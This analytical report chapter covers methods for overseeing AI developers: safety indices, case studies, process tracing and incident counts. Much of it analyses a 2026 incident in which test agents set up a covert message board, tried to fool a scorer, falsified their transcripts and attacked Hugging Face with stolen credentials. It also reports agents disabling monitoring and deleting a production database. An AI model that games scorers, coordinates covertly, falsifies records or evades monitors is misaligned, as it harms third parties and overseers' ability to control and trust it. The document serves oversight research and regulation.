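| Google DeepMind | Yes | C (2.01) | B- | C |
| Meta | Yes | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D- |
| Z.ai | Yes | D- (0.88) | D | C- |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | D- (0.87) | D | C- |
| xAI | No | F (0.65) | D | F |
| DeepSeek | No | F (0.47) | D- | D- |
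| Mistral | No | F (0.33) | D- | F |

Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) covers more companies but measures only how much they disclose about their models. It scored 13 companies, including the image-generator developer Midjourney, on 100 indicators. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that the average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and that training data and the computing power behind models were among the topics companies disclosed least about. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* argues that transparency currently depends mainly on how much each company chooses to prioritise it, and less on industry-wide incentives.

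### Do the scores measure practice or disclosure?

A low score can mean that a company does little about safety or that it publishes little. This is a problem for the Stanford index only if people read it as a safety ranking. The Future of Life Institute wants to grade practice, but it concedes that poor transparency is difficult to distinguish from poor implementation. It cannot verify companies' claims, so it has to assume that official reports are truthful. It also leaves out some important practices, such as investment in protecting a model's parameters from theft, because companies rarely disclose them.

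The grades give some idea of how much disclosure matters. All five companies that answered the survey finished above all four that did not. If answering had nothing to do with the grades, this split would occur only once in 126 times. Luck played some part, since Z.ai finished just 0.01 points above Alibaba Cloud, but the five averaged 1.83 and the four averaged 0.58.

Part of the link exists because the index counts answering the survey as one of its ten indicators for information sharing. If the experts weighted those ten equally, the survey would make up only a sixtieth of the overall grade, far too little to explain the gap. Two other explanations are harder to rule out. Answering gives the experts more evidence of good practice, and companies with good practices have more reason to answer.

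The *current harms* domain depends less on disclosure, because four of its nine indicators are results on safety tests that outside groups maintain. The ranking changes in this domain, with Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud both getting a C-, ahead of Meta's D-, even though Meta scores higher on information sharing and Alibaba Cloud never answered the survey. xAI and Mistral still fail, which suggests that limited disclosure isn't the only reason for their poor overall grades. The comparison is rough, since the domain also covers privacy, safety incidents and military use, and Meta may have scored poorly on those.

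High grades also need careful interpretation. Anthropic has the best grade for information sharing, yet METR judged from private evidence that the company's public risk report understated how fast its development was accelerating. OpenAI leads in risk assessment because of its broad set of tests and varied outside testers, but that grade did not reflect whether its test environment could contain its models. In July, its agents broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face.

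An index could deal with part of this problem as GAO does, by marking missing information separately from practices that a programme has not adopted. Each company would then get one figure for the share of indicators with enough evidence to judge and another for its grade on those indicators. But silence would no longer lower a company's grade, so companies with something to hide would have less reason to answer. This trade-off would be smaller for a regulator that can compel answers.

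### From participants to the industry, and from year to year

A portfolio review most safely supports claims about its participants during the assessment window. Claims about the industry depend on which companies count as part of it. METR's pilot had four participants, while the Future of Life Institute graded nine companies and the Stanford researchers graded 13. If METR had confirmed a safety practice at all four of its participants, between 44% and 100% of the institute's nine companies would have that practice. A count of companies also gives OpenAI and Mistral equal weight. METR's four participants might run most of the industry's agent sessions, but nobody publishes the totals needed to check.

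Comparisons between years are less reliable because the group under review keeps changing. In the British portfolio, red projects rose from 31 to 34 in a year while the portfolio shrank from 213 to 189, so the red share went from about 15% to 18%. NISTA attributes this to changes in the portfolio's membership rather than to a significant deterioration in performance. The figures partly support this explanation, since only three of the 42 projects that left were red. If none of the remaining 171 projects had changed rating, 28 would still have been red, so the departures alone would have raised the red share to about 16%.

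The UK government cut the portfolio to about 80 projects in April 2026, in line with a commitment it made the previous November, according to its *Government refocuses major projects to boost delivery of national priorities*. The next annual totals will therefore cover a very different set of projects.

GAO reduces the problem by restricting some comparisons to programmes in both its current and previous reports. This year it analysed the causes of cost changes in 32 such programmes. Even a matched group can mislead, though, because programmes do not leave at random. The Defense Department cancelled two programmes that had received the questionnaire, and if cancelled programmes tend to be troubled, the remaining programmes look better than the full group would have. In the British portfolio, projects often leave because they have succeeded, which makes the remaining ones look worse.

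Changes to the questions also make scores harder to compare across years. Stanford CRFM revised the original indicators for the first time in the 2025 edition and made several of them stricter. Four of the 13 companies were also new. If, for illustration, those four averaged 20 points, the other nine would have averaged about 49, and the new companies would account for half of the 18-point fall in the average score. Stanford HAI reports that Meta's score fell from 60 to 31. The new companies cannot explain that drop, but the stricter indicators might explain some of it. Scoring the 2024 evidence against the 2025 indicators would show how much.

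The Future of Life Institute carried over 35 of its 37 indicators from its previous edition, but the group of companies answering its survey changed. Cumming (2025) reported in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* that five companies answered for the winter edition. Five also answered in the summer, but xAI, which had answered every earlier survey, did not, and its grade fell from D to F. Its practices may have got worse, or the experts may have had less information to judge by. The institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, which is consistent with either explanation.

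METR tentatively planned to run a similar exercise in late 2026. To measure a trend, it would need to include the same four companies, ask the same questions and apply similar redaction rules. The models would be new, but the results would still be comparable if the questions were always about each company's most capable model at the time. Readers would also notice if a company dropped out, because they know who took part in the first exercise, though they still would not know why it had left.

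## Case studies and investigations of single incidents

Portfolio reviews can show which developers have adopted a safety practice, but they rarely explain why something went wrong at one of them. To find that out, overseers need a *case study*, which Gerring (2004), in *What Is a Case Study and What Is It Good For?*, defines as the intensive study of a single unit to understand a larger class of similar units. The unit can be a developer, a model, a purchase or an incident. People who commission an incident investigation may want to understand only that incident, but readers usually draw conclusions about other developers from it.

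### How researchers choose a case

Suppose a regulator has enough staff to study only one of the hypothetical developer's 100 training runs. If it picks a *typical* run, with an ordinary size, team and set of safety documents, it can learn how the safety procedure usually works and which steps people skip. However, it must first know enough about all 100 runs to tell which are typical. An *extreme* case, such as the largest run or the one with the most breaches, shows how serious problems can get. It may also expose faults too small to notice elsewhere, but it is a poor guide to the average run.

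Researchers can also choose a case because of what a theory predicts about it. *Case Study and Theory in Political Science* (Eckstein, 1975) describes *least-likely* and *most-likely* cases. A least-likely case is one where the theory has the worst chance of holding. If it holds there, it probably holds in easier cases too. *Five Misunderstandings About Case-Study Research* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) gives an example. A clinic wanted to know whether organic solvents caused brain damage in people who worked with them. It picked a workplace that followed all the safety rules, rather than sampling workplaces at random. If workers there had brain damage, workers at less careful companies probably did too.

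A most-likely case is one where a theory should hold most easily, so a failure there is strong evidence against the theory. One example is METR's finding that the most capable agents at four leading companies could not make a rogue deployment robust.

Both arguments depend on ranking the cases correctly. A spotless workplace, for example, might have used a more toxic solvent than its neighbours.

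### Tracing a cause within one case

An investigator who cannot compare rates because there is only one case can use *process tracing*, which means working out what traces each possible explanation would have left and then looking for them. *Guide to Methods for Students of Political Science* (Van Evera, 1997) describes two useful kinds of test. A hypothesis must pass a *hoop test* to remain plausible, but passing does little to confirm it. A *smoking-gun test* looks for evidence that would hardly exist if the hypothesis were false. Finding that evidence nearly proves the hypothesis, but failing to find it does not refute it.

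For example, suppose a monitor at the hypothetical developer stops working one night, and an investigator suspects that an agent session switched it off. The session could have done so only if it was running when the monitor stopped, so the investigator can drop the suspicion if the session started an hour later. A command in the session's log that switches off the monitor would be a smoking gun.

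Bayes' rule gives the strength of each piece of evidence *E* for a hypothesis *H*:

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{P(E \mid H)}{P(E \mid \text{not } H)}$$

Suppose the investigator starts with a 20% suspicion that the session was responsible, or odds of 1 to 4. The session was running at the right moment, but so were half of that night's other sessions, so this doubles the odds to 1 to 2, a probability of 33%. The investigator then finds the command in the log. Because logs are incomplete, the command would appear 60% of the time if the session was responsible, and perhaps 1% of the time if it wasn't. Finding it therefore raises the odds sixtyfold, to 30 to 1, a probability of 97%. If the command had not been in the log, the probability would have fallen only to 17%.

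Investigators rarely have measurements of these percentages, so they have to estimate them. Writing the estimates down at least lets investigators who disagree see which piece of evidence they disagree about.

### The dispute over generalising

Social scientists have argued for decades about how far anyone can generalise from a case. *Case Study Research* (Yin, 1984) distinguishes generalising to a population from generalising to a theory. Case studies support only the latter, just as a laboratory experiment supports a theory without being a sample of all experiments. Studying a second case under similar conditions is then like repeating the experiment.

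Flyvbjerg is more optimistic, arguing that a single case can refute a general claim and that a well-chosen one, such as the solvent workplace, can support a claim about many others. Gerring sees a trade-off in which case studies better show how a cause produces its effect, while studies of many cases better show how large the effect usually is and how widely it applies.

Critics have focused on studies that choose cases because of their outcome. In *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, Geddes (1990) examined the belief that developing countries grow faster when they repress trade unions, which drew support from a few fast-growing countries that did so. When she looked at a wider set of developing countries, the relationship largely disappeared, because many slow-growing countries also repressed unions. King, Keohane and Verba (1994) argue more generally in *Designing Social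 Inquiry* that researchers who look only at cases with the same outcome cannot learn what causes it.

AI incident investigations nearly always examine only developers that had incidents, so they can't show whether other developers did the same things without having one. If five developers lose control of their agents and all five had rushed their tests, rushing looks like the cause unless the developers without incidents rushed too.

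The criticism applies less to other uses of cases. Dion (1998) argues in *Evidence and Inference in the Comparative Case Study* that choosing cases by outcome is legitimate when testing whether a condition is *necessary*. If someone claims that agents escape only when a person has misconfigured the test, examining escapes is the right approach, because one escape from a correctly configured test refutes the claim. Process tracing also avoids part of the problem, since its evidence comes from events within the case. It can show that rushed staff left a safeguard off and that agents exploited the gap, but not how often rushed staff leave safeguards off.

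### How GAO words findings from 13 purchases

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) uses case studies to examine how US federal agencies buy AI. Its methodology statement describes the cases as a "nongeneralizable sample of 13 AI acquisitions". They came from the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and Veterans Affairs and from the General Services Administration, which buys on behalf of other agencies.

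The auditors chose cases that varied in type of AI, contract type, stage of purchase and effect on the public, and that included both custom-built and commercial products. For the civilian agencies, they searched public inventories and news reports, then checked with officials that each candidate involved a contract. Agency leaders suggested one case that was not in the public inventory. For the Defense Department, the auditors reviewed a classified list of more than 200 AI activities and picked four. In total, they analysed 44 contracts and agreements.

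The sampling frame thus varied by agency, and officials influenced which cases GAO saw. This would be a serious defect in a probability sample, but it matters less here because GAO used the cases to find out what kinds of problems occur and how they arise. For example, officials on Maven, a Defense Department programme that analyses images to identify potential military targets, said their early contracts lacked clear requirements, so they could not hold vendors to weekly deliveries. They later added firmer terms.

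GAO words most of its findings narrowly. It reports that officials "from all five of our selected agencies" had trouble understanding what AI costs. The fifth agency was the Commerce Department, where GAO interviewed officials but did not study individual purchases. The auditors do not present the share of the 13 purchases with a given problem as a federal rate, and they say it is too soon to tell which ways of buying work best. For the government-wide claim that agencies "reportedly more than doubled" their use of AI from 2023 to 2024, they rely on the Federal Chief Information Officer.

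GAO studied AI purchases at four agencies and found that none of them systematically collected lessons from buying AI. It confirmed this by reading each agency's policies, so there was no sampling error for these four. GAO addressed its recommendations to the same four agencies, so this finding did not need to generalise to others. All four agreed with the recommendations.

The headings are less precise. One, "Agencies Face Strategic and Programmatic Challenges When Acquiring AI Capabilities", does not mention that the agencies were selected, so a reader who skims could easily take it as a finding about the whole federal government. An AI regulator that publishes case studies could avoid this by writing "selected developers" in its headings as well as in the text.

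### The Hugging Face investigation

The Hugging Face attack of July 2026 is an extreme case, and outsiders have studied it in unusual detail. Two METR staff members and one person from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, produced METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits, from late July to mid-August.

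They agreed with OpenAI on seven questions:

1. Which models took part, and were they for internal use, testing or release?
2. What instructions did the agents have?
3. What were the key actions, and in what order?
4. How did the agents reason, and how did their reasoning change?
5. Did they take active steps to conceal what they did?
6. Did they collaborate significantly, and how?
7. Did the test itself contribute to their behaviour?

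OpenAI asked for the last question. The period in scope was 26 June to 13 July, though nearly all the evidence dated from 7 July or later.

The test was ExploitGym, in which an agent must use one specified weakness to break into a practice program and retrieve a hidden string of characters. On 8 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on it, intending to keep them isolated from one another. Some tasks were impossible, and ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30 to 40% of its target programs cannot be broken into through the specified weakness.

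Many agents, usually ones with impossible tasks, began looking for ways to cheat. Some discovered that they could leave messages for one another in a shared store of software packages, which became an unauthorised message board. About 1,200 agents used the board to send more than 70,000 messages and files. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the hidden strings. But their written reasoning shows that they expected an automated scorer to read their transcripts and reject any string they had obtained the wrong way. Hundreds of agents worked on fooling this scorer, although OpenAI had not set up such a check.

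On 10 July, one agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet and posted them to the board. On 11 July, agents broke into the company's servers, and about 700 joined the attack. Activity fell sharply on 12 July, when many agents' runs ended at the same time for reasons METR does not know.

About 95% of the agents involved were copies of an unreleased research model, which OpenAI calls its "highly-persistent internal model". The others were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model that OpenAI was running without its usual filters against hacking.

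The inquiry into the agents' motive is an example of process tracing. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, written before the METR team's findings came out, reported that the agents wanted to steal test solutions. That explanation does poorly on a hoop test, because agents who attack a company to steal answers should not already have them. These agents could already produce the hidden strings, and many were confident that their tasks had no legitimate solution. Their messages and reasoning suggested that they wanted to look at records of other test runs to learn how the scorer worked. METR concludes that this "seemed" to be the main motive. The caution is reasonable, since a worked solution could still have helped some agents, and 700 agents may not all have had the same aim.

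### What 100 messages showed about the transcripts

The investigators had two main sources. One was a copy of the board with about 1.2 million entries. Most of these were fragments of roughly 6,000 files, and about 63,000 were separate messages. The other was about 1,300 transcripts, each containing one agent's actions and reasoning.

At first the investigators had far fewer transcripts. By the end of the first visit, OpenAI had given them about 285, selected by searching for signs of the break-in. To see how much this set left out, the investigators drew 100 board messages at random and looked for the agents that had written them. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators found the writers of only three. OpenAI searched again and found six. It then drew a larger sample and estimated that the set covered roughly 30% of agent activity.

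Even a sample of 15 was enough to suggest that the transcripts probably covered less than half of the attack messages. The investigators counted 3 in 15, which gives an exact confidence interval of 4% to 48%. OpenAI's higher count shows that the investigators' search had limited sensitivity, but OpenAI's larger sample confirmed the conclusion. OpenAI invited the investigators back and added 1,196 transcripts, some of which they already had, using a simpler search for agents whose transcripts mentioned the board.

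The investigators then repeated the test with 100 new messages from 7 to 13 July. An AI analyst found the exact action that wrote the message for 93. For 6 more, it found an agent that had probably written the message, or a script that had, but not the exact action. It could not trace the last one. (The rows of METR's table add up to 101, so one of the counts is probably off by one.) METR estimates from this that the agents in its transcripts were responsible for "well over 95%" of the board's activity.

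That is a fair best estimate, but the sample alone supports a slightly weaker claim. With 99 of 100 messages traced to an agent, the exact interval runs from about 94.6% to almost 100%. The count also depends on the AI analyst making no false matches.

Some agent transcripts are incomplete because they stopped early or lost stretches when the agent's working environment reset. METR therefore estimates that its transcripts record a bit over 90% of board activity. This is consistent with the 93 exact matches, whose interval runs from about 86% to 97%.

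Both estimates apply only to the main board. The agents also used other channels, including at least one other part of the package store and outside file-sharing services. OpenAI estimates that the main board carried at least 95% of the unauthorised messages sent through the store, but METR did not check this carefully. An agent that used only other channels could be missing from both the transcripts and the sample used to test them.

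### Falsified records

The fuller set of transcripts also showed that agents had falsified some of their own records. At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contained entries that misreported the agent's actions or their results. All the cases METR found were small and obvious tests of the method. In the reasoning METR saw, agents were always trying to fool the automated scorer, not people.

The 7% figure is a lower bound. METR used AI models to search the transcripts, and the search missed falsified entries by the agent that had founded the message board. The search would also have been more likely to catch clumsy falsification than skilful falsification. METR does not rule out large-scale falsification, but argues that it is less likely because METR would then expect to have seen some cases of middling severity, and it saw none.

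Estimates of intent depended heavily on the definition. METR's final search found that at least 20% of agents showed clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. Earlier searches with looser criteria, which also counted some other ways of tampering with the scorer, gave about 50%.

False entries weaken process tracing because they can imitate a smoking gun. In the example of the disabled monitor, finding the command in the log raised the investigator's suspicion from 33% to 97%, assuming that an innocent session would contain such an entry only 1% of the time. If other agents can plant entries and that chance is 20%, the same command raises the suspicion only to 60%.

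The message board has a similar weakness. OpenAI copied it on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator access to the system that ran it. METR thinks the agents are unlikely to have altered the board in any way that mattered, but can't rule it out. An overseer can reduce this risk by requiring developers to store copies of logs where agents can't reach them, and by checking the logs against another party's records. METR did some of this checking, and the transcripts show the agents losing access on 13 July, when Hugging Face reported cutting it off.

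### The AI analysts

The transcripts are about as long as 10,000 typical novels, according to Semafor. At eight hours a novel, one person would need about 40 working years to read the transcripts. The investigators therefore gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI.

The AI analyst was the same model that had made up about 5% of the attackers, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless-looking description, and the analyst did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators had a second AI analyst review the case, it suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, since the other agents on the board had approved the submission.

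The AI analysts also made plain mistakes. One left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and another reported differences between two sets of transcripts that did not exist. Together, the AI analysts produced well over a thousand pages, more than the investigators could check. METR ran twelve automated searches of the full set of transcripts but did not have time to read much of the analysis from three of them, including the one on how agents evaded security checks.

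In a post archived by The Code, one of the investigators wrote that they had no strong reason to expect the AI analysts to sabotage the work. METR did not notice any of the AI analysts lying, but it is not confident it would have noticed. It says it could not have done the study in the time available without AI, and that it is less sure of these findings than of those from incidents small enough for people to examine.

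People could read enough messages to confirm that agents had attacked Hugging Face together. The finding that agents rarely tried to deceive humans is less certain, because it depends on the AI analysts having recognised deception whenever it occurred.

### Who set the terms

METR published a proposal for investigating such incidents the day before it reached its agreement with OpenAI. The access it asked for, which The Decoder summarises, was much broader than what the investigators then got.

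| METR's proposal | The Hugging Face investigation |
|---|---|
| Run all the models involved | GPT-5.6 Sol only |
| Complete transcripts | About 1,300, with a bit over 90% of the main board's activity |
| Interviews with staff | Nine researchers |
| Search the training data for causes | Out of scope |
| Weeks or months for a full investigation | Six days on site |

The investigators' main limitation was that they didn't have access to the model. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident, and that its own researchers couldn't use it either. The investigators therefore couldn't put the model back in a similar situation to see whether it would attack again, or whether it would stop if its task were solvable.

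The agreement also excluded whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, how the behaviour arose in training, whether agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how well OpenAI's safeguards worked. OpenAI has said that agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May and that they kept compromising the company's systems after 13 July, but both fell outside the agreed scope.

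Some critics thought that three people and a few days were far too little to investigate an attack of this size. Others asked why the investigation left out the compromise of OpenAI's own systems, and said that using GPT-5.6 Sol as an analyst would fail badly if AI models were really working together against people. Their most serious objection was that the report was not independent, because OpenAI could remove any non-public information except the general terms of the arrangement, and METR's future access depends on OpenAI's goodwill. One critic said that no other industry would call such a report independent, and wanted the law to require outside investigations of serious incidents.

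METR concedes part of this. It says that the risk of discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in affected its judgement when it drafted the report and negotiated redactions, but it stands by its substantive conclusions. It took no payment apart from the computing credits, and according to a statement at the front of the report, OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions, except where the report notes it. The investigators also point out that OpenAI twice invited them back and supplied more data when they found gaps. Platformer notes that OpenAI was not required to make this much detail public.

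The critics are right about the terms, but this does not discredit every finding. As with METR's four-company pilot, redactions cast more doubt on the reassuring findings than on those that embarrass the developer. Conclusions about anything outside the agreed dates also need caution, because OpenAI set the scope and METR could not confirm OpenAI's stated reason for choosing 26 June as the start.

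### From one incident to other developers

The investigation shows that agents a developer meant to isolate can find one another, organise and attack another company. It also shows much of how they did so. The transcripts and messages document agents looking for ways to cheat, finding a shared system, using it to communicate and then attacking Hugging Face for information about the scorer.

The role of the impossible tasks is a little less certain. They made up perhaps 30 to 40% of the test, but the agents that started looking for ways to cheat had usually been given an impossible one. This suggests that impossible tasks contributed. Because the comparison is within the incident, it also partly answers the objection about choosing cases by their outcome. An experiment with the main model could have tested their effect directly.

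The investigation cannot establish how often agents behave this way in general. About 58% of the agents on the board joined the attack, as did more than 90% of the 533 that had been on it for at least four hours before the attack began. The 700 that joined were at most a few per cent of the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI launched. None of these figures can be used to predict how an agent would behave in another test, because these agents influenced one another. If the correlation between their decisions was only 0.3, the design effect would make the 533 agents equivalent to about three independent ones.

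The test was also close to a most-likely case for this kind of behaviour, because OpenAI had told the agents to hack, given many of them impossible tasks, switched off filters and used an especially persistent model. Finding no such behaviour under those conditions would have been reassuring about ordinary office work, but the attack is much weaker evidence about how agents behave there.

The investigation provides even weaker evidence about the industry as a whole. It covered one company, and it took place because the attack had already come to light. If the industry consists of the nine companies that the Future of Life Institute grades, this case alone shows only that at least one of them has had a large secret collaboration among agents. More transcripts from OpenAI would not show how many of the others have.

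A regulator can still use the mechanism to decide what to ask the other eight. It could ask whether agents in separate tests share any system that lets them leave messages, how many test tasks are impossible, and whether anyone watches the agents during a test. To estimate how often such incidents occur, it would also need to know how many of these tests each developer had run and how thoroughly each had searched the logs.

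## Incident reports and what can be counted from them

Few incidents get the scrutiny that METR gave the Hugging Face attack. For the rest, overseers depend on incident reports, which are usually short accounts of what went wrong, when, and who was harmed. Reports cover far more events than investigations do. But the number of reports depends on how hard a developer looks for incidents and what it discloses, as well as on how much goes wrong, so using it to compare developers can mislead.

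### From an event to a published report

The public can count an incident only if someone detects it, someone recognises it as reportable, the developer reports it, and someone publishes the report.

A developer can fail to detect even a large attack by its own agents. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026), OpenAI claims it learned that its agents had attacked Hugging Face only when Hugging Face told it days later. A less watchful victim might never have told OpenAI about the attack.

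Other cases go uncounted because the developer does not consider them reportable. In spring 2026, OpenAI's agents hijacked a dormant German wiki. NDTV's *Ignored Orders, Concealed Mistakes* reports that OpenAI knew about the hijacking but did not disclose it, on the grounds that it was not a security incident and resembled behaviour the company had already reported. OpenAI acknowledged some other cases, including an intrusion into the software package store RubyGems, only after outsiders made them public.

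The table compares the hypothetical developer with a safer competitor that runs the same number of agent sessions. The competitor has half as many breaches but better monitors. At both companies, staff judge a fifth of the detected breaches reportable and report three quarters of those, and half of the reports are published.

| Stage | Hypothetical developer | Safer competitor |
|---|---|---|
| Breaches in a year | 2,400 | 1,200 |
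| Detected | 600 (25%) | 960 (80%) |
| Recognised as reportable | 120 | 192 |
| Reported | 90 | 144 |
| Published | 45 | 72 |

The safer company publishes 60% more incidents. If the hypothetical developer bought its competitor's monitors, its published count would rise from 45 to 144 even if its agents behaved the same way.

A regulator can calculate how many breaches occurred at each company if it knows what share of them the company detects. It can learn this share, for instance, by planting known breaches in the logs. A company that detects 600 breaches at a rate of 25% had 2,400 in total, and one that detects 960 at a rate of 80% had 1,200. This calculation requires the number of detected breaches, which companies rarely publish, rather than the number of published reports.

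OpenAI's search for incidents shows how searching more thoroughly raises the count. Since the Hugging Face attack, the company has been searching roughly 50 petabytes of data for signs of unauthorised agent activity, according to Reuters' *OpenAI alerts more than 100 groups about rogue AI agent activity*. By 26 September it had notified more than 100 organisations, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). A developer that had as many incidents but never searched for them would have had nobody to notify. The figure also counts organisations rather than incidents, and one agent can affect several organisations.

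### METR's list of 44 agent incidents

For its four-company review, METR compiled *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a list of cases in which AI agents took steps clearly against the user's intention. The list contained 44 cases by June 2026.

| Where the incidents came from | Number | How they got onto the list |
|---|---|---|
| METR's capability tests of models that companies shared | 18 | METR picked the most interesting after a quick review |
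| Anthropic's system cards, the documents it publishes about its models | 21 | An AI agent searched public documents, and METR kept every case with enough detail |
| An OpenAI blog post | 3 | Same search |
| Companies in the four-company review | 2 | The companies shared them anonymously |

Anthropic's documents supplied seven times as many incidents as OpenAI's, and 13 of the 21 came from a single model, Mythos Preview. Readers cannot tell from the list whether these counts reflect how much each model misbehaved or how much Anthropic wrote about Mythos Preview.

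METR judged more than 100 solutions in its own tests to be cheating, and the 18 are a purposive sample of those. There were probably also attempts to cheat that failed. METR excluded tests designed to elicit misbehaviour, which makes sense because the list is meant to show what agents do unprompted, and including them would give the most incidents to the developers that ran the most tests of this kind.

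METR grades each incident on two scales. *Overreach* is how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task, and *deception* is what it did to avoid detection or conceal its actions. Each scale has four tiers, based on how much oversight would have been needed to catch or stop the agent. The lowest tier covers conduct within the bounds of the task, and the highest covers resistance to an active human investigation or shutdown. Claude Opus 4.7 then ranks incidents within each tier. It scores overreach by how hard the same action would have been for a human, and deception by how hard it would have been to discover reliably. Opus 4.7 was also the agent in seven of the incidents, so it was grading its own model's conduct, though METR provides the rubric, prompts and scores so that others can check them.

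Grading incidents by their effect on oversight has an advantage over grading them by harm, because an agent that evades a monitor during a test may hurt nobody, yet the same skill could matter a great deal elsewhere.

Of the 44 incidents, 25 involved both overreach and deception, and in 5 the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. No agent in these incidents effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from its logs. METR infers that routine monitoring could have caught all 44.

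That inference holds for the listed incidents but not for agents in general, because an incident in which the agent erased the evidence would have been much less likely to be listed. The rule of three would give an upper bound of about 7% for zero cases in 44, but it doesn't apply here because the 44 aren't a random sample of all incidents. METR warns that it can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies failed to catch or did not report. In early October, OpenAI reported agents that could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring.

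### Databases built from public reports

Two larger collections do not depend on developers' cooperation. The AI Incident Database, launched in 2020 and now run by a nonprofit, accepts submissions from anyone, mostly news articles. Volunteers and staff review the submissions and group articles about the same event into one incident. The database contains more than 1,000 incidents, including some where harm is only alleged.

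The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that relies more on automation. Software scans news from around the world, groups related articles and labels each event an *incident* if it caused harm or a *hazard* if it plausibly could have.

A typical entry is the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*. A coding agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the database of PocketOS, a rental-management platform, and all its backups. Customers lost reservations and records in a 30-hour outage. An AI model wrote the summary and the explanation of why the event counts as an incident, and the page carries a disclaimer that its contents do not represent the OECD's official views.

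Human editors can catch errors that software would miss, but they can't cover as much news. Both collections largely miss incidents that happen during internal deployment. Customers noticed the PocketOS outage, but if an agent deleted a research database inside a frontier developer, only staff would notice, and journalists would hear about it only if one of them told them.

Changes in press coverage also distort trends. If newspapers assign twice as many reporters to AI, the number of recorded incidents will probably rise even if AI systems cause no more harm. The databases are better suited to showing that something has happened at least once, such as a coding agent destroying a company's backups, and to finding kinds of harm that a regulator had not thought to ask about.

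### The count in California's complaint

California's figure of more than 80 losses of control came from inside a developer, so it may include incidents that no news database could have picked up. But public accounts describe the figure differently. The complaint refers to OpenAI losing control of its agents during testing. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* quotes Attorney General Rob Bonta calling the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents". His office wrote of "at least 80 cyber incidents", according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026).

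These are different claims. An agent that uploads a file to a public website without permission has escaped control, but few people would call that a cyberattack. IBTimes UK points out that the 80 are not separately confirmed attacks. Nobody has published what OpenAI counted as a loss of control, which months the figure covers, or whether the 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face count as one incident or 700.

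The California Attorney General's complaint alleges that OpenAI refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about, and that it answered subpoenas mainly with public material and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. The state makes these allegations "based on information and belief", and no court has ruled on them.

No other developer has published a comparable count. Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI have all reported incidents of this kind months after they happened, according to The Indian Express's *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*. So the figure can't show whether OpenAI loses control of its agents more often than its competitors do.

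OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that since the attack the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that depart from its instructions or goals. His objection that the suit singles out OpenAI has some force when it comes to the number of incidents, since a company that searches its records for months will find more incidents than one that doesn't. It is a weaker answer to the allegation that OpenAI ignored or missed signs of escaping agents in the weeks before the attack, which would be serious however many incidents there were.

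OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* on 16 September, together with six incident reports. Under the framework, any employee can flag a case, and the company's safety and alignment teams decide whether to disclose it. OpenAI aims to publish straightforward cases within 6 business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*. Complex cases have no deadline. These may well include the most serious ones, so a count of recent reports is likely to understate how serious incidents are.

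No public information links OpenAI's six reports to California's 80. Some describe behaviour that may not count as losing control, such as hiding mistakes from users. One describes an unreleased model that altered the summaries it used to continue its work, in order to disregard its normal constraints. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* reports that OpenAI found 27 instances of this, so the same behaviour could count as one incident or 27. The oldest of the six cases was from October 2025, eleven months before publication. OpenAI cautions that the reports do not show how often misalignment occurs and are not a full account of known cases.

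### What the law requires developers to report

Mandatory reporting should make counts less dependent on what companies volunteer, but the legal definitions are narrow.

| Rules | Report goes to | Deadline | In effect from |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery | January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | January 2027 |
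| EU, AI Act with its Code of Practice | The European Commission's AI Office | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | August 2025 |

SB 53 requires developers to report four kinds of *critical safety incident*:

1. Someone gains access to a model's parameters, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk causes actual harm. The law defines such risks as ones that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.
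3. A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to elicit that behaviour.

If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. New York's law, as amended, largely follows California's definitions.

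The Hugging Face attack might not qualify. There are no reports that it injured anyone or did damage on anything like that scale, so only the fourth category could apply. The agents did try to fool an automated scorer that they believed was reading their transcripts. Lawyers could argue about whether this amounted to deceiving OpenAI to get around its controls, and whether it showed a higher catastrophic risk. Most lesser escapes during testing would presumably fall outside the definition, so the hypothetical developer could have 2,400 breaches in a year, report none and still comply with the law.

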